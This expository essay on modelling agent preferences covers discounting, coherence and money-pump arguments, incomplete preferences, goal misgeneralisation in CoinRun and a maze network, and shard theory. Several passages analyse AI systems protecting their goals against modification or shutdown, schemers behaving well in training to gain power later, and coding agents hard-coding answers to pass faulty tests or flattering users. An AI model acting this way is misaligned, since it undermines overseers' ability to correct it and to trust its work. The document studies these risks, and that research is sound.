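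The bias has to be moderate. An AI that sent a reminder at every step did badly, and so did one whose exponential curve discounted the future too little. The stand-in's advantage over an AI that learned the discount rate from experience also shrank when the goal was further away. The stand-in differed from the hyperbolic model in more than its curve. It assumed that reminders had the greatest possible effect, while the hyperbolic model used their true effect, so some of its advantage over that model may have come from this assumption.

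These experiments show that a false model can be more useful than a true one when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another. If reminders were more of a burden, the false model's bias could be a disadvantage. All the people were simulated, in environments of 8 to 20 states, and Moore and colleagues left out preference reversals, so the results do not show whether an exponential model could plan commitment devices for someone like Beth.

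### Fitting preferences and errors together

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, whose choices may also reflect their preferences or their mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner. In one game, contributing tokens lowers the player's own payoff but helps the partner. In another, the players risk a loss if they contribute too little between them, and in the third they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Choices also affect an environmental score, which earns the players nothing.

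Apart from a constant scaling factor, the utility function is

U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental score. The weights θ measure its concern for money, for the partner's share of it, for equality and for the environment. Five further parameters describe how its choices depart from maximising this function: how noisy they are, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses at random. Abels and colleagues estimated all of these together.

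They also instructed the models to adopt particular priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They then fitted the parameters to some scenarios and predicted choices in others, comparing the joint model with four rivals:

| Rival model | Preferences | Decision errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | As instructed | None |
| B | As instructed | All five fitted |
| C | As instructed | Only noise fitted |
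| D | Fitted | None |

The joint model generally predicted better than A, better than D on most measures, and better than B and C on all six measures in every game. The comparison with B is the most informative because it shows that the models' choices departed from their instructions systematically, in a way the error parameters could not account for. A and D are easy to beat because they allow almost no errors and so predict badly whenever one occurs. None of the rivals combined fitted preferences with simple noise, so these comparisons do not show whether the other four error parameters were needed.

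The estimated weights also varied between games. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.985 in the game with a risk of loss but 0.423 in the shared-resource game. The models' priorities may not have changed, because taking less in the shared-resource game can also increase a player's own earnings, which makes restraint weak evidence of concern for the environment. Parameters fitted in one game still had some predictive value in the others, and in most cases predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a model of a perfect planner with the instructed preferences.

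Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prove a unique division between preferences and errors. It rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image by assuming that the noise parameter cannot be negative, so it can never describe a model as systematically favouring what it values least. Their starting assumptions also favour careful planning over error unless the choices suggest otherwise. These assumptions are reasonable but do not come from the data.

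### Whether preferences are the right thing to infer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a perfect method for inferring preferences would miss much of what guides people. People construct their rankings of options from reasons and values, such as whether a film is artistic or an action is honest. An observer who does not know these reasons will struggle to predict how someone will respond to a new kind of option.

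Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values cannot be compared. A person may have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a prosperous one without political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good, which a utility function cannot represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model in which people evaluate the options by several standards, combine these evaluations as far as they can, and then decide.

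The strongest reply is that a utility function can take these standards as its inputs. An observer could estimate how much weight someone gives to artistry, humour and length, rather than assigning a number to each film, and use those weights to predict her opinion of films she has not seen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this approach but think it is not enough, because judging whether an action is helpful takes complex reasoning about another person's goals, and because weights do not explain why someone accepts a particular trade-off. The first objection is not a serious problem for the reply, since a utility function's inputs can be as complicated as necessary. As for the second, an observer can predict a person's choice without knowing why she accepts a trade-off, provided her weights stay the same in new situations.

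Incomparable values are a more serious difficulty, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people showed incomplete preferences. A slightly higher salary in one country should settle the matter for a would-be emigrant who is merely indifferent, but it may leave her just as torn if she cannot compare the two lives. Where small improvements do settle people's choices, a utility function over their values may still describe those choices well.

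## Whether capable agents are pushed towards a single fixed utility function

People reverse their plans, respond to wording and struggle to compare some of their values, yet they have also built cities and landed on the Moon. Some writers infer that an AI system could likewise become very capable without a fixed goal function. Their argument has three premises:

- People are capable agents, and they learned much of what they do.
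- People do not have a fixed goal function.
- Advanced AI systems are learned agents too.

If these are all true, advanced AI systems may also lack a fixed goal function.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, argues against a common picture of advanced AI, in which a "wrapper" with a single, unchanging goal decides which of the system's skills to use and when. In the post's view, the system's capability comes mostly from the skills, since having the goal of making paperclips does not give an AI the ability to win at chess. Humans became far more capable than other apes, apparently without a wrapper. Their goals change over time, and they often welcome the change.

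*Contra "Strong Coherence"* (DragonGod, 2023) extends the argument to other animals. Mammals value play, friendship and love for their own sake, although these values probably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce. DragonGod takes this as evidence that selection for one result produces many values that depend on context, as shard theory also holds. DragonGod describes the essay as low-confidence speculation.

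The human example shows that an agent can be as capable as a person without a fixed goal function. It is much weaker evidence about what AI systems will be like, because evolution and childhood differ greatly from the training of a language model. Evolution may also not have finished making people consistent. One reply to DragonGod argues that the first species able to build an industrial civilisation will start building machines more consistent than itself long before evolution could remove that species' biases.

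### Two money pumps

On the opposing side, Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that competitors find and exploit an agent's inconsistencies, which pushes it to remove them. A self-improving AI would also look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. If removing them took few enough resources, it would end up behaving like an expected-utility maximiser.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates the cost with a job candidate and a corrupt dean. The candidate holds contract A, but she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean lets her swap A for C for $20, then C for B for another $20, then B for A for a third $20. She agrees each time because she is getting a contract she prefers, and she finishes with her original contract and $60 less. If the contracts were worth fixed amounts a, b and c to her in dollars, these choices would require

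c − a ≥ 20, b − c ≥ 20 and a − b ≥ 20

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 60, so no such amounts exist.

The hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.03 is open to a similar pump, since a trader can charge her to exchange the $50 she is due on day 60 for $60 on day 70, and charge her again on day 60 to reverse the exchange. The most she would pay for each trade is the difference between the values she puts on the two payments:

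| Date of trade | Value of the $50 | Value of the $60 | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50/2.8 = 17.86 | 60/3.1 = 19.35 | About $1.50 to get the $60 |
| Day 60 | 50 | 60/1.3 = 46.15 | About $3.85 to get the $50 back |

The trader can take more than $5 from her by charging slightly less than these amounts, and leave her with the $50 she was due anyway.

This pump works only if she is naive. A sophisticated discounter with the same preferences would foresee on day 0 that she would reverse the exchange, and would refuse to pay for it. A resolute one would pay the first fee but stick to the exchange on day 60. An agent can therefore avoid this pump by predicting its own behaviour or keeping to its plans, without changing its non-exponential discounting.

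Inconsistency can be wasteful even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, describes a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he spends more money to save fewer lives. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if each life had a consistent price, at least when the options are small compared with his budget. The example shows how an agent should pursue a stable aim, but it assumes that the administrator has one, so it doesn't show that a capable agent must.

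Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects both premises of the argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility. The first premise is that any agent that violates one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is open to a series of trades that guarantees a loss. The second is that advanced AI will not be open to such trades. Together they imply that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, and an agent that does so acts as if it maximises expected utility. Bales adds that we could predict nothing from this conclusion without some restriction on the utility function.

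### Preferences with gaps

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention exploitation, so the first premise needs a separate argument for each axiom. A defender of Yudkowsky's essay complains that critics focus on this theorem and overlook better ones, such as the complete class theorem. That theorem does concern dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative does better in at least one circumstance and no worse in any other. The theorem shows that an agent avoids dominated strategies if and only if its policy maximises expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that capable agents must have them.

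Completeness is the most important axiom to test, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume it. An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap, which means that it has no preference between two options and still has none when one of them is slightly improved. For example, a would-be emigrant may be torn between job A in a democratic country and job B in a prosperous one, and remain torn if one salary rises slightly. Suppose A− is job A with $500 less pay. If she swaps A for B and then B for A−, she ends up with her original job at $500 less pay.

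But her preferences do not force her to make these swaps. She could follow the rule of never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up A, she would refuse A− and keep B. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming, she can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference.

According to Bales, the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any exploitation argument for completeness works for AI. Bales suspects that one does work if "preference" means only a disposition to choose, but he does not develop the point. The disagreement matters in practice because Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain useful without resisting shutdown. This proposal could fail if capable agents tended to complete their preferences.

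Other philosophers also defend incomplete preferences. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only Suzumura consistency, not completeness or transitivity. Suzumura consistency forbids preference cycles that contain a strict preference. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, offers a rule for making a series of choices with incomplete preferences. The agent considers whole plans and selects one that is acceptable at the time of choice. The rule is meant to keep the agent from accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain.

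A critic of Petersen's rule replies that the agent still completes its preferences, only at the start. If an agent commits to a plan at the outset, its later choices may look as if it had no gaps in its preferences. This is a reasonable worry for anyone relying on those gaps for safety. But two runs of the same agent could commit to different plans, and then a utility function fitted to one run would not predict the other.

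Incomplete preferences still rule out some choices. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes holds contract A and which holds contract B, and someone then adds $100 to the left envelope. Both envelopes give the emigrant an even chance of each contract, and the left one also gives her $100. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality therefore requires her to prefer the left envelope, even though she has no preference between the two sets of contents whichever way the coin landed.

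Continuity is also hard to defend with a money pump. Bales considers an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or any smaller chance. This looks strange, but it does not expose the agent to a certain loss. An AI that assigned infinite badness to infinite suffering might behave this way, and an adversary could not easily profit from it, because the AI would also consider whether its money could prevent more suffering elsewhere. Bales suggests that modellers could assume continuity for convenience.

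### Committees and contracts

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, suggests modelling an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members each maximise their own utility function and can each veto any change. If one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee will keep whichever topping it has. Nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, because it never accepts a trade that makes any member worse off. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite set of options. He speculates that people resemble such committees.

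*Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that the members would do better to merge. In its example, John and David are sharing a pizza, and each assigns a utility to each of three toppings.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom even when a series of trades would have led to pepperoni.

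Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that the contract shifts some of their chance of mushroom to pepperoni and leaves their chance of anchovy unchanged. If it shifts ten percentage points, each gains 0.1 units of expected utility. Once no such contracts are left to sign, a single utility function describes the committee's choices.

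This is a good argument that some committees have a reason to merge, but it depends on several assumptions, most of which Wentworth acknowledges. John and David must agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find a contract that appeals to both. They also have to plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore future offers when they trade. If they could foresee that anchovy would lead to pepperoni, they could accept both trades as a package without resolving their general disagreement about anchovy. Wentworth notes that this mix of planning and short-sightedness is more realistic if a designer or a training process chooses the preferences of a short-sighted agent in advance.

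### Whether AI would avoid exploitation

Developers work hard to make AI systems competent and discard those that perform badly, which should make the remaining systems harder to exploit. Bales accepts this but doubts that it makes them fully consistent. He points out that company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards presumably keep voting because the cycles rarely do them much harm, or because voting has other benefits.

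Satisfying the axioms has limited benefits for an AI system, too. A money pump causes harm only if somebody knows about the inconsistency, wants to exploit it and has the right things to trade. Such a person will often have easier methods, such as lying, making threats or using better knowledge of the market. Claudius's customers, for example, got discounts by asking for them, without having to find a cycle in its preferences.

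Making preferences consistent may have considerable drawbacks. The effort could instead have gone into improving the system's knowledge of finance. Exact expected-utility maximisation also takes an impractical amount of computation when the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, although the agent could approximate it. And an AI with cyclic preferences may have a reason not to build a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a successor that drops the last preference and ranks A above C will pay to swap C for A, even though the original system prefers C.

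Bales concludes that concern about exploitation will push advanced AI somewhat closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations that it often faces or where people are likely to exploit it. This seems about right. The argument supports a tendency that is stronger for some kinds of choice than for others, which is a much weaker claim than Omohundro's.

### A pressure without a theorem

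Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the idea of such a tendency against critics who point out that some utility function fits any behaviour. She gives the example of a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for something no better than the original membership. An observer could invent a utility function that favours this sequence. But if the mechanisms inside the assistant actually favour gym access and saving money, and weigh them differently from one choice to the next, the assistant is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

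The pressure could also come from developers who want a less wasteful product, or from competition with more consistent systems. Grace expects this pressure to produce tidier versions of the preferences an agent already has. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones might settle on twelve. It would be very unlikely to start wanting an elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake.

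Grace's version of the argument is more plausible than one that relies on a theorem, but she doesn't estimate how strong the pressure is. She acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of years did not make humans consistent, and that people still make the Allais choices. Her argument also may not apply to a system that has behavioural tendencies but nothing resembling preferences.

### Why consistency does not make goals permanent

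Another of Grace's examples shows that an agent can be consistent without having fixed values, so fixedness needs a separate argument. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not inconsistent, so it has no internal reason to change, but its owner might have a reason to change it. If she refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and her AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have wasted money. The pressure towards a stable price then comes from the owner's preferences, and would disappear if she also valued red balls more on Tuesdays.

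Preferences that change over time need not be wasteful either, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not forbid them. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but as Grace observes, the airline has not exploited her. She wanted to be in Paris for a while. Similarly, a person who buys a piano, loses interest and sells it at a loss may have got what he wanted at each stage.

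Omohundro's reason for expecting permanent goals is that agents will protect the ones they have. Suppose an agent has utility function u and is considering a change to v. If it keeps u, it will follow a plan P that maximises expected utility according to u. If it changes, it will follow some other plan Q that suits v. Because P is the best plan according to u,

EU_u(P) ≥ EU_u(Q)

The agent uses u to make the decision, so it has no reason to accept the change. For example, an agent that loves books will try to prevent anyone from turning it into an agent that burns them.

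The inequality assumes that a change to the utility function affects only the agent's own plan, but Omohundro describes exceptions. An agent might add a desire for retaliation to its utility function and reveal this to its rivals, because a credible threat could deter them from attacking. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a criminal AI might agree to include respect for the law among its goals to avoid being locked up. Omohundro regards these cases as odd, but they may matter a great deal for AI systems that have to bargain with people who can inspect or retrain them.

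Nostalgebraist points out a more basic limitation, which is that the argument applies only to agents that already have a fixed goal and does not explain how they acquired it. A reply to nostalgebraist tries to fill this gap with the example of Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, so each wastes effort undoing what the other has done. Human Alice might chain up the werewolf or cure herself, or the two might agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. Both would gain from having a stable goal, although they disagree about whose it should be.

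The hyperbolic discounter also has this incentive. If she could rewrite her preferences on day 0, she would permanently give payments on day 60 a weight of 1/2.8 and payments on day 70 a weight of 1/3.1. Because these weights are tied to calendar dates, she would never reverse her choice of the $60. If she waited until day 60 to rewrite her preferences, she would permanently favour the $50 instead. So even if agents tend to fix their goals, an observer can't predict which goals they will keep without knowing when they will fix them.

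People have the same incentive, but few participants in the Berkeley experiment would pay even a small sum to commit themselves. An AI system might be able to change itself much more easily than a person could, or its developers might change it. Bales is unsure whether AI systems will modify themselves in this way.

Some agents might have reasons to let their goals change. In another reply to nostalgebraist, Quintin Pope argues that a learning system will sometimes enter situations where its existing values give little guidance. For example, someone with ordinary moral values choosing between charities might adopt a more general principle, such as maximising total happiness, but restrict it wherever it conflicts with her commitment not to steal or kill. Her old values shape the new one, but they also change somewhat. One commenter on DragonGod's essay similarly argues that agents may resolve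 their worst internal conflicts and still not want to become maximisers in every context, because that would override values they already have.

A changing goal can be hard to distinguish from a fixed one that the agent is still learning how to achieve. For example, an AI might be designed to do what its users want but be unsure what that is. It would revise its ranking of actions whenever it learned more about its users, even though its underlying aim stayed the same. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to check whether new information explained each revision.

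Even if learned agents never develop fixed goals, they might build other systems that have them. A commenter on DragonGod's essay suggests that a designer could place any capable system inside a loop that evaluates plans against a fixed objective. This would be inefficient but does not seem impossible. The argument from humans therefore applies best to agents whose goals come from training alone.

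### What each side predicts

DragonGod asks for evidence that systems become more consistent with more training or greater size. If the pressure is strong and general, cycles in their choices should become rarer even where nobody could profit from them. On Bales's weaker view, most of the improvement should come in situations that are familiar or where exploitation is likely. If capable AI resembles people, cycles and framing effects could persist in systems that excel at planning and mathematics. Researchers have begun to measure such cycles in language models.

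An experimenter can test for preferential gaps by adding a small bonus to one of two options. If an agent divides its choices evenly between jobs A and B because it is indifferent, an extra $500 for A should lead it to choose A. If it has a preferential gap, the bonus may make no difference. Noisy choices can also hide the effect of a bonus, so the experimenter should check that the agent reliably chooses job A with the extra $500 over job A without it.

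To test whether an agent's goals are fixed, experimenters have to vary the date, the task or the wording while keeping the outcomes and the agent's information the same. They can also let the agent prevent a change to its goals by sacrificing some performance on its current task. An agent that protects a fixed goal should accept a reasonable loss of performance to keep it in any context, apart from the bargaining cases that Omohundro describes. An agent with changeable goals might accept the change, or resist it in one context and welcome it in another.

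A tendency to gather money and computing power would be poor evidence that an agent has a fixed goal. As noted in another reply to nostalgebraist, an agent whose goals kept changing would still find such resources useful for most of those goals.

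## What training puts into a learned agent

Arguments about exploitation and consistency concern what kind of agent would do well, and they leave open what training changes inside an agent. For a reinforcement-learning policy, we can follow that change exactly because the training rule is a short formula.

### What a reward does to a policy

A policy is usually a neural network whose weights, written θ, determine the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in situation s. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, the agent acts, a reward R arrives, and the algorithm changes the weights by

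Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the probability of the action the agent just took, and α is a small number that sets the step size.

Suppose a game character can go only left or right, and goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single number. θ starts at 0, so p is 0.5. For this policy, the gradient after a move to the right is 1 − p. The character goes right and picks up a coin worth 10. With α = 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and p rises to 0.62. A coin worth 5 would have raised p to 0.56, and no coin would have left it at 0.5. The reward determines how much the behaviour changes. The policy never receives the reward as an input, so deleting the reward function after training would not change how the character acts.

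Many practical algorithms compare the reward with a prediction of it, so that an action becomes more likely only if the reward was higher than predicted. A network has to learn to make that prediction, and this network may share weights with the policy, but the policy need not use the prediction when choosing an action.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued on these grounds in 2022 that it is a mistake to assume trained agents try to maximise their reward. Imagine a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training strengthened its interest in rubbish, not in buttons. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would gradually train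 the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up.

The last step, which resembles Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals, works only for a robot that has goals and thinks about its own training. The rest of Turner's case is stronger. Nothing in the formula makes reward the agent's goal, so a claim that a particular agent pursues reward needs evidence about that agent.

### The coin and the end of the level

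The same formula shows why a reward can leave an agent's goal undetermined. Suppose the game character has two weights, one on "this way is right" and one on "this way is towards the coin". If the coin is always to the right during training, every update changes both weights by the same amount. When the coin is later on the left, the two weights cancel out and the character is equally likely to go either way. If the first signal is twice as strong inside the network, one update makes the character go right, away from the coin, 82% of the time. More training with the coin on the right would increase that percentage.

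The best-known real case comes from *CoinRun*, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents started at the left of each level and earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the trained agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

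In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar territory. When the method for deciding when to ask relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had gone wrong. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, although every reward the agent had received came from the coin.

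More varied training largely fixes the problem in this game. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere. But the varied levels have to be common enough. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end and misses those coins still averages 9.99 out of 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can produce an agent with the wrong goal when such levels are rare enough. It proposes minimising the worst-case regret instead, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent got. Running to the end has a regret of 10 in the unusual levels, so this kind of training penalises it however rare those levels are.

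The CoinRun agent always heads for the end of the level. If that is a goal, it is a very stable one, although CoinRun is sometimes cited as evidence that trained agents lack stable goals. The agent may not have a goal at all, since "move right and jump over things" is also a short description of its behaviour. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the original definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that a goal explain the agent's behaviour better than a description without one, and that the agent earn a low reward, but it does not formally define how low. CoinRun is a clearer example of failed prediction. An observer who saw only the training levels and inferred that the agent wanted coins would have predicted its behaviour correctly until someone moved the coin.

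### When pursuing reward pays

An agent that wanted reward for its own sake would also have gone to the right in CoinRun. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same point about three popular forecasts, in which powerful AI pursues reward, has a mixture of context-dependent habits, or has some almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three kinds of AI could behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours, and in their best-adapted forms they behave identically during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes the third kind as a schemer, which behaves well in training because that will give it power later. The mixture of habits is a "kludge", and might include hard-coding the answers to test cases and flattering the user.

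However, when the reward differs from what the designers intended, an agent that pursues the reward can earn more of it than one that pursues the intended task. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 for each program that passes its tests, and 5% of the tasks have faulty tests that reject correct code. An agent that aims only to write correct code succeeds on 90% of the ordinary tasks and none of the faulty ones, averaging 0.855. An agent that works out what the tests will accept and writes that could match it on the ordinary tasks and pass all the faulty ones, averaging 0.905. A policy-gradient algorithm will tend to favour the second agent.

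Even this would not establish that the agent wants reward, because a habit of hard-coding answers whenever the tests look broken would earn the same score. Training on varied tasks may favour a more general interest in whatever the grader wants, since that interest would also help with tasks such as essay writing, where a habit about tests is useless. But an algorithm can strengthen this interest only if the interest sometimes influences what the agent does. Turner originally thought this unlikely early in training. He has since acknowledged that language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, and he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect it to emerge from ordinary training alone. A critic of his argument adds that a network with memory can learn during an episode which actions earn reward. Even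 a simple policy-gradient algorithm might therefore produce an agent that contains its own reward-driven learning process.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats reward as one of a family of similar targets, which also includes influence over the AI's behaviour once it is in use. An agent that consistently pursued one of these targets would come close to having a fixed goal function. But Redwood Research uses "motivation" for any pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result, and one of its examples is a motivation to close every bracket in a piece of code. An agent could have thousands of such motivations without any coherent long-term goal.

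### Shard theory

Reward is also ambiguous in theories of human learning. In his slides, de Font Reaulx describes two requirements that are in tension. Reward should be simple enough to correspond to innate signals in the brain, but it should also be something a person is trying to achieve. Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, drops the second requirement. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced it as a view of AI that emphasises similarities between training and human learning within a lifetime.

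*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, describes values as influences on decisions, called shards, that are active in some contexts and not in others. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, her brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. Those thoughts become more likely in similar situations and over time develop into a value. She comes to care about her friends, and may never think about her reward system.

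The theory has no standard formula, but a simple way to write the idea down is

score(a) = g₁(c)·v₁(a) + g₂(c)·v₂(a) + …

where vᵢ(a) is how strongly shard i favours action a, and gᵢ(c) is how active that shard is in context c. If every g were constant, this would be an ordinary utility function with several ingredients. Consider the woman who plans on Sunday to start work early on Monday. Say that starting early scores 10 on ambition and 0 on comfort, and staying in bed scores the reverse. On Sunday evening at her desk, with activations of 0.8 for ambition and 0.2 for comfort, getting up wins by 8 to 2. In a warm bed on Monday, with activations of 0.3 and 0.7, it loses by 3 to 7. Neither v has changed.

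This account makes different predictions from present bias, because a shard responds to cues, whereas a discount function depends on how far away the reward is. If Alice gives in to doughnuts because of a shard, the smell from the shop should matter even when she is no closer to eating one, and a shop she cannot see or smell should tempt her less than a visible one at the same distance. The theory could also accommodate framing effects, if "saved" and "die" activate different values. As with prospect theory, though, someone would still have to work out in advance how people will respond to a new description. *Shard Theory*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, suggests that some shards may be sophisticated enough to model as negotiating with one another, and that this could explain why people act against their better judgement and why moral reflection changes their values.

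For AI, the theory predicts that training will produce several values, each tied to something that accompanied reward, and that the situation will determine which dominates. In an early test, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, studied a network that had learned to find cheese in randomly generated mazes (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

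Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes containing a square where the network had to choose between the two. Guessing "cheese" every time was right in 71.4% of cases, while a statistical model that used three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese, was right in 82.4%. The network's choice was therefore partly predictable from the maze.

A single utility function could explain some of this, because an agent that likes cheese, likes the corner and dislikes walking will go for the cheese when it is close. But straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. When walls are in the way, being close in a straight line does not shorten the walk, so it should not matter to an agent that cares only about where it ends up and how far it travels. It would matter if seeing cheese nearby activated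 a cheese-seeking shard. The network might also just be worse at detecting distant cheese, which would be an error rather than a preference.

Mini and colleagues then found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer, about halfway through the network, tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the network towards a location the experimenters chose. This did not work for every location, and moving the cheese itself was more effective, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

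The main objection to shard theory is that context-dependent values may be temporary. An agent that can reflect has the same reason to settle conflicts among its shards as the pizza committee's members have to strike a bargain, and a lasting settlement would amount to a single utility function. Some writers who accept shard theory's account of how values form also believe that people would discover a stable underlying utility function if they reflected for long enough. Others think uncertainty about one's own values is normal for any sophisticated learner, not a flaw it would outgrow.

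The objection is reasonable for agents that can examine and change themselves. It does not apply to the maze network, which cannot reflect. For agents in between, which probably include language models, the outcome may depend on when they reflect, as it would for the hyperbolic discounter if she could rewrite her preferences. Another objection is that people's values are partly heritable, while shard theory emphasises each person's history of reinforcement. This objection is less damaging, since genes could influence what a person finds rewarding, and it has little bearing on AI.

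### How averaging produces hyperbolic discounting

Inconsistency over time can also come from parts that are individually consistent. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms discount exponentially for a practical reason. With a discount factor γ, the value of a situation is the next reward plus γ times the value of the situation that follows:

V(s) = r + γ·V(s′)

An agent can learn V from this equation one step at a time. The equation has no equally simple hyperbolic version, because the ratio between one step's weight and the next keeps changing. But an agent can learn several exponential values side by side, each with its own γ, and average them. If it spreads the discount factors evenly between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away gets a weight of

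∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = [γ^(t+1) / (t+1)]₀¹ = 1/(1+t)

This is the hyperbolic function with k = 1. Averaging γ^(kt) in the same way gives 1/(1+kt).

Even three discount factors come close:

| Delay | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | Average | 1/(1+t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 steps | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 10 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
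| 11 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

An agent that uses the average takes 10 now over 15 one step later, because it values the delayed 15 at only 7.5. If both rewards come 10 steps later, it values them at about 1.2 and 1.6 and prefers to wait for the 15. Its preference reverses even though, of the three discounters, the two impatient ones always favour the 10 and the patient one always favours the 15. Over long delays the impatient ones give both rewards almost no weight, so the patient one's preference determines the agent's choice.

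The integral is Sozou's calculation in another form, with γ = e^(−h) for a daily risk h. The person in Sozou's model keeps to her plan because she updates her estimate of the risk as time passes. An agent that averages fixed discount factors makes no such update, so it reverses its plan.

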